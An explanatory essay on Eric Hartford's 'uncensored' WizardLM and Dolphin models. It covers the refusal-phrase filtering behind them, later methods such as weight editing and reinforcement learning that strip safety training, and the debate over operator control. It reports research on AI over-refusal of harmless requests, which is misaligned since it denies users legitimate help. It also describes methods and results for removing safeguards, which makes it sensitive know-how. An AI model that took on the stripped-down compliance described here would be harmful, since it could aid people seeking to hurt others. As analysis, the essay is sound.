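# Eric Hartford's uncensored models and the dispute over refusals in open chatbots

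## How Hartford made the models, and what the filtering left in place

Eric Hartford, a software engineer formerly at Microsoft, became known in 2023 for releasing "uncensored" versions of open chatbots. He took the data that other developers had used to train their chatbots, deleted the moralizing and the refusals (answers in which a chatbot declines a request), and trained the models again on what remained. The resulting models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and alter them.

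By mid-May 2023 Hartford had released WizardLM-Uncensored, in sizes from 7 to 30 billion parameters, and Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored. On 15 May Hartford posted the essay "Uncensored Models", which explained the method and argued that whoever runs a model should decide how it behaves. Dolphin, the longest-running of the model series, followed on 2 July. Much of this work appeared under the name Cognitive Computations, a group Hartford founded, now called Quixi AI.

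Hartford accepted refusals in some chatbots. Two weeks after the essay, he released Samantha, a companion chatbot, and told readers, "Don't ask me to uncensor her." GPT-4 wrote Samantha's training conversations under Hartford's rules, which prohibited sexual roleplay and advice on illegal or harmful acts.

### Where open chatbots got their refusals

Chatbots like these are trained in two rounds. In the first, a developer trains a network on an enormous body of text until it is good at predicting what comes next. The result, called a base model, only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same kind. The second round, instruction tuning, continues the training on pairs of requests and answers and turns the base model into an assistant.

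The second round of training, instruction tuning, seems mostly to settle what sort of reply a model gives, since a base model can apparently already make sense of a request. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) trained base models on answers alone, without the requests. The models could still handle a wide range of requests, and human raters found most of their replies acceptable, while the untouched base models rarely produced a valid reply. Hartford made a similar point in an interview for 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, saying that "the information is already in the base model."

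In early 2023, good example answers for training chatbots were scarce. Writing them by hand is slow, so open projects typically got them from ChatGPT. WizardLM's developers generated their 70,000 pairs of instructions and answers with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. But ChatGPT declines some requests, and its refusals went into the dataset as answers to imitate. Hartford explains in *Uncensored Models* that a model trained on such pairs learns when to refuse and in what words. He calls this inherited behavior "alignment", by which he means the refusals, warnings and value judgments built into a chatbot. Researchers use the word much more broadly, for getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

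The essay's example is a puzzle from the WizardLM data. The prompt asks the model to play a spy who must hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success, using the last letter of each, so that no AI system notices. The recorded answer is a refusal to help with "illegal or unethical activities, including espionage". The request is a word game, and it has no solution as posed because the message has thirteen letters and the list has five quotations. A useful answer would have pointed that out. Training on this pair makes a model more likely to refuse a request because it contains the word "spy".

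Later experiments suggest that Hartford had found a real fault. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals of harmful requests. Refusals in such data typically open with a stock phrase ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") and then give an explanation. Tuned on both parts, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. It refused, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. The stock phrase caused much of this over-refusal. When Kim and Kim cut the phrase and kept the explanation, the same model answered 71% of the questions, which reduced needless refusals by about half. Compliance with truly harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. A developer who dislikes the refusals inherited from ChatGPT could therefore remove the stock phrases instead of deleting the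 refusals entirely.

### The WizardLM filter

Hartford used a script to search the answers in WizardLM's training data for phrases typical of refusals and moralizing. Wherever the script found one, it deleted both the request and the answer. Hartford had adapted it from a script that others wrote for Vicuna, another open chatbot. Hartford then repeated WizardLM's original training on the shorter dataset, starting again from LLaMA, the Meta base model on which WizardLM was built. The new model therefore had no need to unlearn the deleted refusals, since it was never trained on them.

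Eight days after the essay, in *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*, the programmer Simon Willison checked what the script had removed. The original file held 70,000 examples and Hartford's held 54,974, a reduction of 15,026, or about 21%. (Confusingly, Hartford's file is the one with "unfiltered" in its name.) Willison sampled the deleted examples at random and soon noticed some that looked like accidents. In one, the user asked for the most frequent digit in a text but didn't include the text. The script deleted the example even though the assistant had responded appropriately, by apologizing and asking for the missing text.

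Willison then found the script, which contained a long list of strings. The list included "I'm sorry," so the script removed polite requests for missing information along with the refusals. It also included "respectful", which could appear in advice on writing to a difficult landlord, and "I'm an", which might begin a line of dialogue in a short story.

The file sizes hint that the filter also deleted a fair amount of ordinary material. The deleted examples were 21% of the rows but roughly 27% of the data (35 of 130 megabytes), so on average they were longer than the ones that stayed. If most of them had been curt refusals, they would probably have been shorter. Long answers are more likely to contain a string the filter searches for, so it probably deleted a fair number of long, useful answers because of a single word, though Willison did not count them.

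The crude matching matters most for the claim to have removed bias. Hartford set out to remove "refusals and biased answers", and the essay objects partly to ChatGPT's politics, which Hartford finds liberal and progressive. A list of phrases can't detect a slant. It keeps an answer that argues one side of a tax debate without apologizing or appealing to ethics, but deletes an even-handed answer that recommends a respectful discussion. One reader asked under the essay how anyone could identify biased answers automatically, and whether the filter wouldn't just add a different bias. The worry is reasonable, because fifteen thousand deletions, many of them triggered by moral vocabulary, must change the mix of what is left. Neither the essay nor Willison's comparison measures in which direction. It is safer to say that the filter removed answers containing certain phrases, including some good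 answers.

The model's description claims less than the essay. According to Quixi AI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, the point of dropping the moralizing was to let others add alignment "of any sort" separately, for example with a LoRA, a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains and attaches to an existing model. Hartford calls this composable alignment, in which values and limits are a replaceable layer on top of a model that has none built in.

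### Dolphin

Hartford gave a far larger dataset the same treatment for Dolphin. Microsoft researchers had described Orca, a fairly small model trained on GPT-4 answers that included long explanations. In *Dolphin*, his July 2023 announcement, Hartford guessed that Microsoft might release the model but keep the data, so he and a group of open-source engineers rebuilt the data. They took prompts from FLAN, a large public collection of language tasks, and collected about 1 million answers from GPT-4 and about 3.5 million from GPT-3.5. After removing duplicates, they filtered out "instances of alignment, refusal, avoidance, and bias", though Hartford again gave no test for bias.

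The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing, but by November 2023 Hartford was calling the original 13-billion-parameter Dolphin "a flop" and assembling refurbished servers in a garage to train its successors. New versions then came quickly. According to *dolphin-2.5-mixtral-8x7b*, when the French company Mistral released its Mixtral model on 8 December 2023, Hartford hurried to train Dolphin 2.5 on it before the official launch was complete. The recipe stayed recognizable. *Dolphin 2.6 Phi-2*, by Hartford and Fernandes, still describes a dataset filtered "to remove alignment and bias", with some of Samantha's empathetic conversations restored by popular demand.

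Dolphin 3.0 changed more. *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, by Hartford, Gitter and BlouseJury, lists public instruction datasets as its sources, including two that Microsoft had by then released under the Orca name. Dolphin 3.0 also changed how people were supposed to add their own values. In 2023 Hartford had expected them to train a LoRA, but with 3.0 they use the system prompt, the standing instructions that whoever runs a model gives it before the user's first message: "You set the system prompt. You decide the alignment." A system prompt takes a minute to write and needs no training, so composable alignment is available to anyone who can type. But the description of Dolphin 3.0 promises only that the model will try to follow the prompt.

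### Why the filtered models went on refusing

On 3 June 2023, within three weeks of the essay, Hartford wrote that two newer models, "despite being trained with no refusals, were still refusing". Hartford concluded that the base model must have formed opinions from the text it was trained on, and built a model called Based-30b to draw them out by tuning LLaMA on a small set of conversations in which a chatbot talks freely about its views. Hartford wrote "I didn't teach it this" after Based-30b called capitalism a flawed system and supported freedom of gender identity.

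That evidence is thin, because the training conversations were Hartford's own plus a well-known interview with Google's LaMDA chatbot, and some of the content may have come from those conversations. But if Hartford was right, some of the slant that the essay blames on OpenAI was already in LLaMA before it was trained on any of ChatGPT's answers, and filtering the instruction data could not have removed it.

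Hartford stated the limit most plainly in reply to a complaint on Hugging Face, the site where Hartford publishes models. A user had asked a Dolphin model built on Mistral 7B how to make an illegal drug, and it had responded with a warning and a suggestion to seek help. In the thread, *Model is not uncensored*, Hartford answered that the user had misunderstood the word "uncensored": "It means there's no refusals in the instruct dataset." The base model had leanings that Hartford could not undo without training it on many examples of unethical requests answered in full, which Hartford called "a step I am unwilling to take". Hartford advised working with the system prompt instead.

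In reply, the user reasonably asked how the refusals could come from Mistral 7B itself, since the untuned model will continue any text.

The answer is probably how the text is framed. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a September 2024 post, reports an experiment that put 100 harmful requests to three base models, laid out as an exchange between a user and an assistant. The base models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. One of the three was LLaMA 1 7B, the base of Hartford's smallest WizardLM, which Meta trained on text from before ChatGPT existed. It refused about half, although some of its refusals looked more like confusion than objections to the request. Another base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13% in a plain layout and 100% when the prompt opened with a sentence about a helpful and polite assistant. A base model predicts what comes next, and a polite assistant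 usually declines a harmful request. Mistral 7B may well continue anything a user types into it without a chat layout. Instruction tuning trains it to respond as an assistant, even if the examples contain no refusals.

Refusals that the script missed may have helped too. An and colleagues trained models on answers without the requests, and included refusals among the answers. These models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on requests paired with answers. If a model can work out which requests to refuse without seeing examples of them, a few oddly worded refusals that the phrase list missed would have more effect than their number suggests. No published work appears to have tested this on Hartford's data, but it fits what he saw.

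Filtering the instruction data has a more limited effect on newer base models, because some already refuse many harmful requests before instruction tuning, and the filtering does not directly remove that caution. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, before any instruction tuning, a Ministral base model refused 29.5% of 200 harmful requests, a LLaMA 47.5% and a Qwen 97.5%. It suggests that developers may now filter the text used in the first round of training for safety or add safety examples to it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes deliberately adding reflection on safety to that first round. Attacks on the resulting base model succeeded about 3% of the time, or 1% in a variant, compared with 10% for an ordinary base model.

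In 2023 a reporter for 404 Media ran a Dolphin model built on Llama 2 7B and asked it questions that ChatGPT refuses. It first answered a question about suicide with a warning and a hotline number, and it first responded to a request for a plan to persecute a minority by explaining why the question was a bad one. When the reporter pressed, it complied both times. Hartford's two model families gave different answers to a question about race and intelligence: Dolphin rejected the premise as unscientific, while WizardLM-7B-Uncensored went some way toward accepting it. A few prompts from one reporter can't establish how often any of this happens, but they are evidence against the flat statement on the WizardLM-13B page that an uncensored model "has no guardrails", since Dolphin had some, though they were weak.

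People now use "uncensored" for models made in different ways, and the Hugging Face thread shows why it helps to distinguish them. Refusal filtering stops teaching a model to refuse and leaves in place whatever the base model does by itself. Training for compliance, which Hartford would not do, teaches the model to answer what it would otherwise decline. Weight editing, often called abliteration, directly changes a finished model's parameters to suppress refusals. It draws on the finding, discussed in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), that refusal depends on a surprisingly simple feature of a model's internal activity.

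The later Dolphins have moved away from plain filtering. They come from a separate organization, dphn, to which Quixi AI now refers anyone looking for Dolphin. Dolphin X1 8B, which Featherless' *Dolphin X1 8B* (2025) dates to 14 October 2025, starts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model Meta had already tuned as an assistant. AlphaNeural's *Dolphin X1 8B* reproduces its makers' description of it as an effort to "directly uncensor" that model. The Venice edition, listed by OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025) in July of that year, also starts from an instruction-tuned model, in this case a Mistral. Hartford had once tried tuning Dolphin from an instruction-tuned Mistral, disliked the result and gone back to the base model. Leaving refusals out of the new data is less effective with such models, because they already refuse some requests and the training has to undo that.

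The Dolphin project says openly that it used reinforcement learning to remove safety alignment from X1 Trinity Nano. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the behavior its makers want, so this method is much closer to teaching compliance than to Hartford's 2023 recipe. The latest activity listed for the Dolphin account on Hugging Face is a set of updates to another model, Venice-Role-Play-Uncensored.

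## Hartford's case for control by whoever runs the model

Hartford concedes in the essay that it is "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous and controversial questions, and rates OpenAI's alignment "actually pretty good" for general purposes. Refusals also help protect the company behind a service legally and politically. The description of one Dolphin model, dphn's *dolphin-2.2-70b*, advises people to add their own alignment layer before offering the model as a service.

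The dispute is mainly over who decides what a model refuses. "I do not oppose alignment," Hartford told 404 Media in 2023. He thought it belonged with "the service providers", so that Catholic community services, Planned Parenthood, Disney and Chick-fil-A could each have an AI that suited them. This is control by the operator, meaning whoever runs a model as a service for others. The essay is mostly about a user who runs a model on a home computer. That user is also the operator, so "whoever runs the model decides" covers both roles. When an operator has customers, the operator decides for them, so a visitor to Disney's chatbot gets the refusals that Disney picked. By the same principle, OpenAI may put whatever refusals it likes into ChatGPT. Hartford can object only when those refusals appear in models that OpenAI doesn't run.

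The essay gives four arguments for this position. Some of the objections below come from GPT-4. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford recounts that he asked it to explain why the essay was wrong, then to write a reply in the essay's favor. He published both and judged his own argument stronger "and, of course, correct." GPT-4 wrote each side on request, so neither text carries any authority, but a few of the objections are good.

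### Every group deserves its own model

People disagree about values, both between and within countries, and Hartford infers from this that no single alignment is correct. Even if one were, he adds, there is no reason it should be OpenAI's. He says open source is about letting people choose, so Democrats, Republicans, Christians, Muslims and every other interest group deserve their own model.

Taken literally, "every" includes extremists, and the GPT-4 rebuttal includes the example of a hate group that wants a model to spread its ideology. The counter-rebuttal is that the police should deal with such groups and that restricting the tool could suppress free speech. That is a fair answer if the group only wants help expressing lawful opinions, but a much worse one if it wants help with violence, because the police may arrive after someone is hurt.

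The argument also has a gap, because disagreement about values justifies different models only where groups disagree. Most Christians and Muslims, and most Democrats and Republicans, would agree that a chatbot shouldn't help a stranger plan a bombing, so pluralism gives no reason to delete that refusal. Deleting refusals also doesn't give any of these groups its own model. Somebody still has to adapt the result to Muslim or Republican values, and decide which Muslims' or Republicans' views to follow.

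Somebody also has to decide what counts as bias, as Hartford did when he chose phrases for the filter. He could reply that he doesn't need to be neutral, since anyone who dislikes his filter can publish a different one. I think that reply works, but it makes WizardLM-Uncensored another model that reflects its maker's views, when Hartford wanted it to be a neutral base for everyone else to build on.

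A model built to reflect particular values can also misstate facts. RightWingGPT was a conservative counterpart to ChatGPT that the researcher David Rozado built and never released. According to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Researcher Builds RightWingGPT to Highlight Potential Bias in AI Systems*, it praised free-market capitalism, played down the consequences of climate change and, when pressed, repeated right-wing misinformation. A related complaint in the GPT-4 rebuttal is that a model can comply with every request and still give inaccurate answers. The reply in the counter-rebuttal is that what is "helpful" or "accurate" is often subjective. Helpfulness is often subjective, and a Catholic model and a secular one can reasonably differ on abortion, but not on factual questions such as the lethal dose of paracetamol.

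### Refusals get in the way of legitimate work

Hartford's next argument is more practical: some lawful and worthwhile uses need material that aligned models decline to produce, so models that will produce it should exist. He gives the examples of erotic roleplay and novels with murderers and rapists in them, such as *Game of Thrones*. He also mentions curiosity, arguing that wanting to know how someone builds a bomb is very different from building one.

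In 2023, others shared Hartford's view that chatbot makers' rules were too strict. The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2023) compared chatbots' rules on hate speech and false information with international human rights standards and found that the rules did not match them. It acknowledged that those standards do not directly bind private companies.

How often current models refuse harmless requests depends heavily on the test. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put 7,664 prompts to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The six models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the harmless questions on XSTest, the older test on which Kim and Kim's small Llama did badly. They refused between 15.2% and 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer and harder collection of harmless prompts.

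Over-refusal has therefore nearly disappeared on the old test but remains common on the new one. Both tests use prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones, so neither percentage measures how often a model refuses everyday requests. The tests also don't measure how a model handles a long, violent scene in a novel, which is closer to Hartford's complaint.

Jordan has better evidence on curiosity. He took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that the models refused on some tries and answered on others. He then replaced each with a request for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the new versions every time. A curious person can apparently get quite far by asking how something works. But these were borderline requests, and Jordan left out plainly harmful ones, so the experiment doesn't show how models respond to questions about bombs.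 Asking for an explanation also doesn't help every novelist, since some need the usable text itself, such as a villain's convincing blackmail letter that someone could also send in real life.

Hartford's argument is weaker when he calls erotic roleplay legal without qualification. Weiss and Sternlicht, in *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*, report that some of the companions are portrayed as children and that the trade raises hard legal questions. His argument still holds for roleplay between an adult and an adult character, but "uncensored" also covers roleplay with child characters.

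A bigger problem is that deleting refusals may do little for legitimate uses. The best comparison comes from *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. They trained one copy of Llama 2 7B on a large instruction-tuning mixture that includes the kind of data behind WizardLM, and another on the same mixture after removing refusals by searching for stock phrases, much as Hartford had. Removing them reduced the model's refusals of XSTest's harmless questions only from 9.6% to 8.4%, but raised its compliance with plainly harmful requests from 20.8% to 59.1%.

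That result comes from one small model and one test of over-refusal, so I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers. Still, the model became far more willing to comply with harmful requests, with barely any gain on harmless ones. Rewriting the refusals, as Kim and Kim did, looks more promising. When they also named the particular act in the explanations, their Llama model answered 80% of the XSTest questions and complied with only 4% to 5% of harmful requests.

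### "It's my computer"

Hartford's best-known argument is about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He reasons that an owner decides what a tool does, and that a model running on the owner's computer is a tool, so it should answer the question instead of arguing. He compares it to a toaster, a car, a lighter and a knife. QuixiAI's *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored* adds a gun to the list, and the condition that users are responsible for what they do with the model and can't blame it afterwards. By Dolphin 3.0, Hartford and colleagues were describing the model as "an extension of your will".

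The toaster example makes Hartford's case look easier than it is, because burnt toast affects only the toaster's owner. Knives, lighters and cars can hurt people who had no say in how they were used. "My lighter burns what I want" is no defense for burning a neighbor's house. Hartford doesn't deny this, but he thinks the law should deal with the person and leave the tool alone, as it largely does with knives.

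One objection in the GPT-4 rebuttal is that AI, unlike a toaster, can have far-reaching effects on society. This is true but too vague to be much use, since cars have had enormous effects on society too. The example in the counter-rebuttal is in fact the car, on the grounds that we let people drive and punish those who break the rules. It is a strange choice for Hartford's side, because drivers need licenses, cars carry number plates, and manufacturers have to fit brakes and seat belts. If models are like cars, there should be rules for the people who make them as well as for those who use them.

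A knife is the better comparison for Hartford, but it fails in two ways. First, a model can supply part of the plan, which a knife can't, though how much this adds to what a search engine already offers is disputed. Second, making users responsible only works if someone can find them. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) points out that developers can't monitor what people ask an open-weight model on their own machines. Knife makers can't monitor their customers either, but an attacker has to be present at a stabbing, while someone with a model can write a thousand threatening messages from home.

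Even if we accept the whole comparison, it doesn't establish a right to publish altered models for everyone, as Hartford did. Owning a computer is a good reason to be allowed to alter the software on it, but an owner's right to modify a car doesn't settle what a garage may sell. Hartford could reasonably argue that people who can't retrain a model deserve the same freedom as people who can, but that would be an argument about access, not property.

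### Does a separate layer need an empty base?

Hartford's last argument gives people who like refusals a reason to want uncensored models. He argues that composable alignment, as a separate layer, has to be built on a model that has no alignment of its own: "Without an unaligned base, we have nothing to build alignment on top of."

The word "nothing" is too strong. Operators routinely adjust models that refuse, using system prompts and further training, and the recent Dolphins themselves start from models that other companies had already trained to refuse. When Dolphin 2.5 refused a user's request, Hartford again recommended a system prompt, although by the essay's reasoning, putting a layer on top of a model that already has leanings should not work.

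Other developers have built something like Hartford's design from a different starting point. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports on Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto. At the end of August 2026, it released a version of GLM-5.3, a finished open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, with many of the safeguards removed. The company also sells a "Policy Gateway" for adding rules and audits, which it advertises in *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*. This is a commercial form of composable alignment, although an advertisement is not evidence that the gateway works.

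A research example gives Hartford more support. The experiments in *QA-LIGN* (2025) began with an uncensored Llama 3.1 8B and trained safety into it. The researchers also used the uncensored model to judge its own progress, because models with thorough safety training often refuse to assess harmful material. The uncensored model was a convenient base for this work, but someone had made it by retraining Meta's official release. The project therefore needed a compliant model, though not one that had been compliant from the start.

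I think a weaker version of the argument is right. A compliant base model isn't necessary, but it makes layers easier to add and more predictable. A separate filter can block a compliant model's answer but can't supply one that a model has refused to write. Suppose a clinic wants frank advice for people who inject drugs. If the model gives frank advice, the clinic can add restrictions on other subjects fairly easily. If the model refuses to discuss injecting, the clinic has to try to change that with a system prompt or retraining, and the model may still refuse in some conversations.

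*WILDTEAMING at Scale* offers some evidence on how well this works in practice. It removed the inherited refusals, because some declined at first and then complied anyway, and added 200,000 safety examples of its own. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked suspicious, with proper answers. The model trained on the new mixture complied with 3.1% of harmful requests, down from 20.8% with the original data, and refused 8.8% of the XSTest questions, about the same as before.

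This supports Hartford on one point, since it shows that a developer can discard refusals inherited from ChatGPT and do better with a purpose-built set, though OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the replacements. But the result doesn't show that safety training forms a removable layer. The general and safety examples went into a single training run, and nobody can afterwards remove the safety part and substitute another group's values.

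Commercial services have layers separate from the model. Jordan found that Anthropic's Opus 5 declined 1,584 of the 7,664 prompts, and that a separate classifier that screens incoming requests accounted for 794 of these refusals, or 50.1%. Anthropic could presumably change the classifier without retraining the model. So a large share of a leading chatbot's refusals can come from outside the model, as Hartford wanted.

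This doesn't support a broader conclusion. Opus 5 wrote the other 790 refusals itself, so the classifier is added to an aligned model, and Anthropic controls both. The arrangement also varies a lot between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol had 146 such blocks, and Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 had no input blocks. Moving refusals into a separate layer doesn't make them more sensible, either. Of the 794 prompts that the classifier stopped, 517 came from collections labeled harmless. On FalseReject, it blocked 13.0% of the prompts, in addition to the 15.7% that Opus 5 itself refused.

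### One model, three owners

Suppose three people download the same filtered model. The first is a novelist who runs it at home and wants help with a murderer's inner monologue. Hartford's case is strongest here, because the novelist is both user and operator, the work is lawful, and hardly anyone else is affected. If the model still refuses to write some scenes because of what it learned as a base model, a system prompt may be enough.

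The second runs a company and wants a chatbot for the public. Hartford's own account is that this company should add a layer, and the same instruction appears in the Dolphin description. The company can then choose rules that may suit its business much better than OpenAI's would, but its customers can't choose them. If a customer asks for a gory story and the company has ruled out gore, the chatbot refuses, and the customer can't argue "it's my computer" because the computer belongs to the company. Control has moved from one firm to another, which may be an improvement for customers, particularly if they have several firms to pick from, but it doesn't give the person asking the questions the freedom that the essay promises.

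The third downloads the model and adds nothing. This could be another novelist, someone who wants to harass a former partner, or someone who puts the model on a chat server full of teenagers without reading the instructions. Hartford holds all of them responsible for what they do. That assigns blame, but the former partner and the teenagers would probably also want protection from harm beforehand.

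Hartford could offer a little of that without giving up his principle by releasing the model with modest limits switched on and telling owners how to switch them off. The limits wouldn't stop the harasser, who would switch them off, but the careless server owner would have some in place by default. The novelist could switch them off in a minute, and the company would replace them with its own.

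## How open-weight developers and users received the models

The first reactions on Hugging Face were warm. On 8 May 2023, Delcos (2023) told Hartford that he was "real good, maybe even the best" in *You're doing gods work son*, a thread on the WizardLM-7B-Uncensored page. In another thread, *THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL*, a user jokingly threatened to call the internet police over "thought crimes". Others joined in, and one claimed that the model had scratched a car and stolen apples from the yard. A few comments were serious. One user found the model "refreshingly honest and direct", and another wrote that people should choose their own values, which is roughly Hartford's argument about interest groups.

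Volunteers then made the models easier to run. The full version of a 30-billion-parameter model is too big for most home computers, but a compressed copy takes up much less memory because it stores each parameter less precisely. *Eric Hartford's 'uncensored' WizardLM 30B GGML*, published by a volunteer called TheBloke who took donations, offered fourteen compressed versions, from 34.6 gigabytes down to 13.6. The smallest needed about 16 gigabytes of memory, which many ordinary desktops have. Near the end of the page, TheBloke also copied Hartford's notice that users are responsible for what they do with the model.

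### The "legal issue(s)" report

That same month, a user filed a report on Hugging Face titled *Legal issue(s)*. Hartford had uploaded a complete model built on LLaMA, which Meta had originally given only to researchers, though it soon leaked. The user objected that the parameters were Meta's property and that nobody could legally distribute them in that form. The usual workaround was to publish "deltas", the differences between the new model and LLaMA, which are useless without LLaMA itself. In what was evidently his reply, Hartford said he had meant to post deltas "out of respect, not legal obligation", promised to switch to them that day and thanked the user for the warning.

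Hartford's defenders pointed out that nobody had reported the dozens or hundreds of other altered LLaMA models on the site, and concluded that the user who filed the report really objected to the missing refusals. One accused the user of emailing personal threats to Hartford, and another replied with abuse. A Hugging Face employee closed the thread because of the personal attacks and said the company would investigate the original report.

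By then the quarrel had spread to LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own machines. According to the title of a thread there, the user was threatening and harassing Hartford and trying to get him fired from Microsoft and the model removed. The title ended with "He needs our support." The thread comes first in */r/LocalLLaMA Yearly*, a list of the forum's posts from that year, just ahead of one accusing OpenAI of wanting to crush open models through government licensing. Many of the forum's readers probably saw the two disputes as part of the same fight.

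The claims about threats and about Hartford's job come from his side. But Thompson (2023), in the New York Times report *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech*, wrote that Microsoft had laid Hartford off the year before. If that is right, either the user was trying to end a job Hartford no longer had, or the thread's title was mistaken.

The license was a real problem, whatever the user's motives. Hartford's page offered the model under Apache-2.0, a permissive license that allows commercial use, but he had built it on parameters that Meta had not released on those terms. A calmer participant in the thread asked for the label to be changed to "other", and the reply was "My bad, I'll fix it (sorry!)". Ezi (2023) proposed the one-line change in *update license* on 11 May. The page has since carried the new label, and the model stayed online.

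Hartford had a low opinion of his critics. He wrote in the essay that anyone "simply and utterly against" uncensored models was not a very interesting or complex person. He later explained that he had asked GPT-4 for a rebuttal because it was more likely to be civil than his human opponents, who he said tended toward "shrill demagoguery". His irritation is easy to understand after the events of May. But some developers of other open models, who were not demagogues, also thought chatbots should have some limits.

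### Disagreement among open developers

Open Assistant was an independent chatbot that 13,500 volunteers had helped build in five months. Its developers made a safety system, but co-founder Andreas Köpf told Thompson that in early tests it blocked answers to legitimate questions. Hartford had the same complaint about ChatGPT. Köpf's team set out to refine the system rather than leave it out, as Hartford would have done.

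Some volunteers wanted no moderation at all. One argued in the project's chat room that the model should repeat a racial slur a thousand times if told to. The volunteer chose an offensive example deliberately, believing there should be no arbitrary limits. Several project leaders pushed for moderation, and the two sides drifted apart.

Yannic Kilcher, another co-founder, expected some people to misuse the chatbot but thought the benefits outweighed this. He argued that the harm in fake news comes from distributing it, because ten thousand false articles on his hard drive would bother nobody. He therefore thought platforms such as Facebook and Twitter should deal with the problem. This is a good argument about propaganda, which needs an audience, but it doesn't work for instructions for hurting someone, which need only one reader, or for a chatbot's advice to a suicidal user, which never reaches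 a platform.

Thompson's report appeared on 2 July 2023, the day Hartford announced Dolphin, and brought the dispute to a much wider audience. In the newspaper's own tests, WizardLM-Uncensored declined some prompts, including one about building a bomb, but suggested several ways of harming people and gave detailed instructions for using drugs. ChatGPT refused similar prompts. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the concern "completely legitimate" and asked what solution would suit a society that prizes free speech.

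Hartford told the newspaper that uncensored models were as inevitable as the printing press and the car. "Maybe you could have pushed it off another decade or two," he conceded, "but you can't stop it." A delay that long would matter to anyone worried about the risks, because it would leave enough time to write laws, improve defenses and find out how people misuse weaker models. Even if somebody was bound to release such a model, releasing one early wasn't necessarily a good idea.

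### The Andreessen Horowitz grant

Andreessen Horowitz supported Hartford's side of the dispute with funding. On 30 August 2023, *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023) announced the firm's grants for developers of open AI. It listed "removing censorship from LLM outputs" among the projects that advance the field, along with others such as security research and getting models to run on low-powered machines. The Decoder's *Open source AI projects get a much-needed boost with new grant program* confirms that the first round included work on uncensored models. The firm took no stake in return and said it wanted to spare developers "the pressure to generate financial returns".

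The grant paid for Dolphin's computing, and Hartford told 404 Media that the firm had "no control of the project". The firm's one condition was that it could decide whether he thanked it when he released the model. It also planned a dinner for the grant recipients, hoping it would lead to some startup ideas. Hartford said the firm had no other influence.

There is no reason to doubt Hartford, but a funder can have a lot of influence without giving orders. Andreessen Horowitz's choice of whom to fund helped determine which models were made, and Hartford could not easily have paid for that much computing himself. The firm did not disclose how much it gave.

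404 Media's headline described the result as AI "That Will Tell You How to Kill Yourself", but the article was less one-sided. It quoted Abeba Birhane, who studies racist and sexist bias in training data and has little in common with the people who want a less "woke" chatbot. She also preferred open systems, because outsiders can at least examine a bad open dataset, while OpenAI's is hidden. That is a reason to publish data and models, but not to remove the models' refusals.

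### Users who still got refusals, and the Venice edition

Other users complained that the models were not uncensored enough. In the joke thread about the unethical model, one person reported getting "Sorry, but I cannot provide instructions", then added that the model seemed to need some reassurance. Dolphin's users made similar complaints, and Hartford replied that "uncensored" described the training data.

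That answer became less satisfying as other methods improved. In *Dolphin 2.9.3 Mistral Nemo 12b*, Hartford still described filtering the dataset to uncensor a 2024 release. A year later, the Dolphin project made a model for Venice.ai, a company that sells access to many AI models and advertises privacy. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that Venice commissioned the model and that its makers combined further training with weight editing. *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition* gives the goal as "the most uncensored version of Mistral 24B" and says the model became the default on Venice's site.

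In July 2025, OpenRouter (2025), which sells access to the Venice model, advertised a refusal rate of 2.2%, against 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini. The rates for Claude and GPT-4o-mini are too high for everyday requests, so the test must have consisted largely of prompts that such chatbots decline. The figure also depends on who measures it. In November 2025 a hobbyist edited the Venice model again to make it refuse even less, and the listing for the result, *Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition-heretic-2* (2025), gives 10 refusals in 100 prompts for the original, more than four times the advertised rate. The new version refused 6, which the listing describes as "significantly lower", although the difference is only four prompts.

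The Venice edition fits one part of Hartford's 2023 position, that the company running a service should choose its model's limits. Venice chose to have very few, but customers who prefer a more cautious chatbot can pick a Claude, GPT or Gemini model, which Venice also sells access to, according to 10a Labs.

The Dolphin model offered to the public as the default was made to refuse as little as possible, which fits badly with Hartford's approval of refusals in popular public chatbots. He had also declined to train a model on unethical requests answered in full. Weight editing doesn't require such examples, so he technically kept to that decision, but the result is much the same.

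It is hard to tell how far Hartford changed his mind. 10a Labs says the commission came from the creator of the Dolphin family, but Dolphin now has its own organization, separate from Hartford's group. His recent public statements are mostly about other things. In May 2026, the newest post on his blog introduced a programming language he was building. He does not appear to have given up the principle, since the core values that Quixi AI lists include "Democratizing AI" and "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations", a play on the American right to bear arms.

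### Heretic and the argument about power

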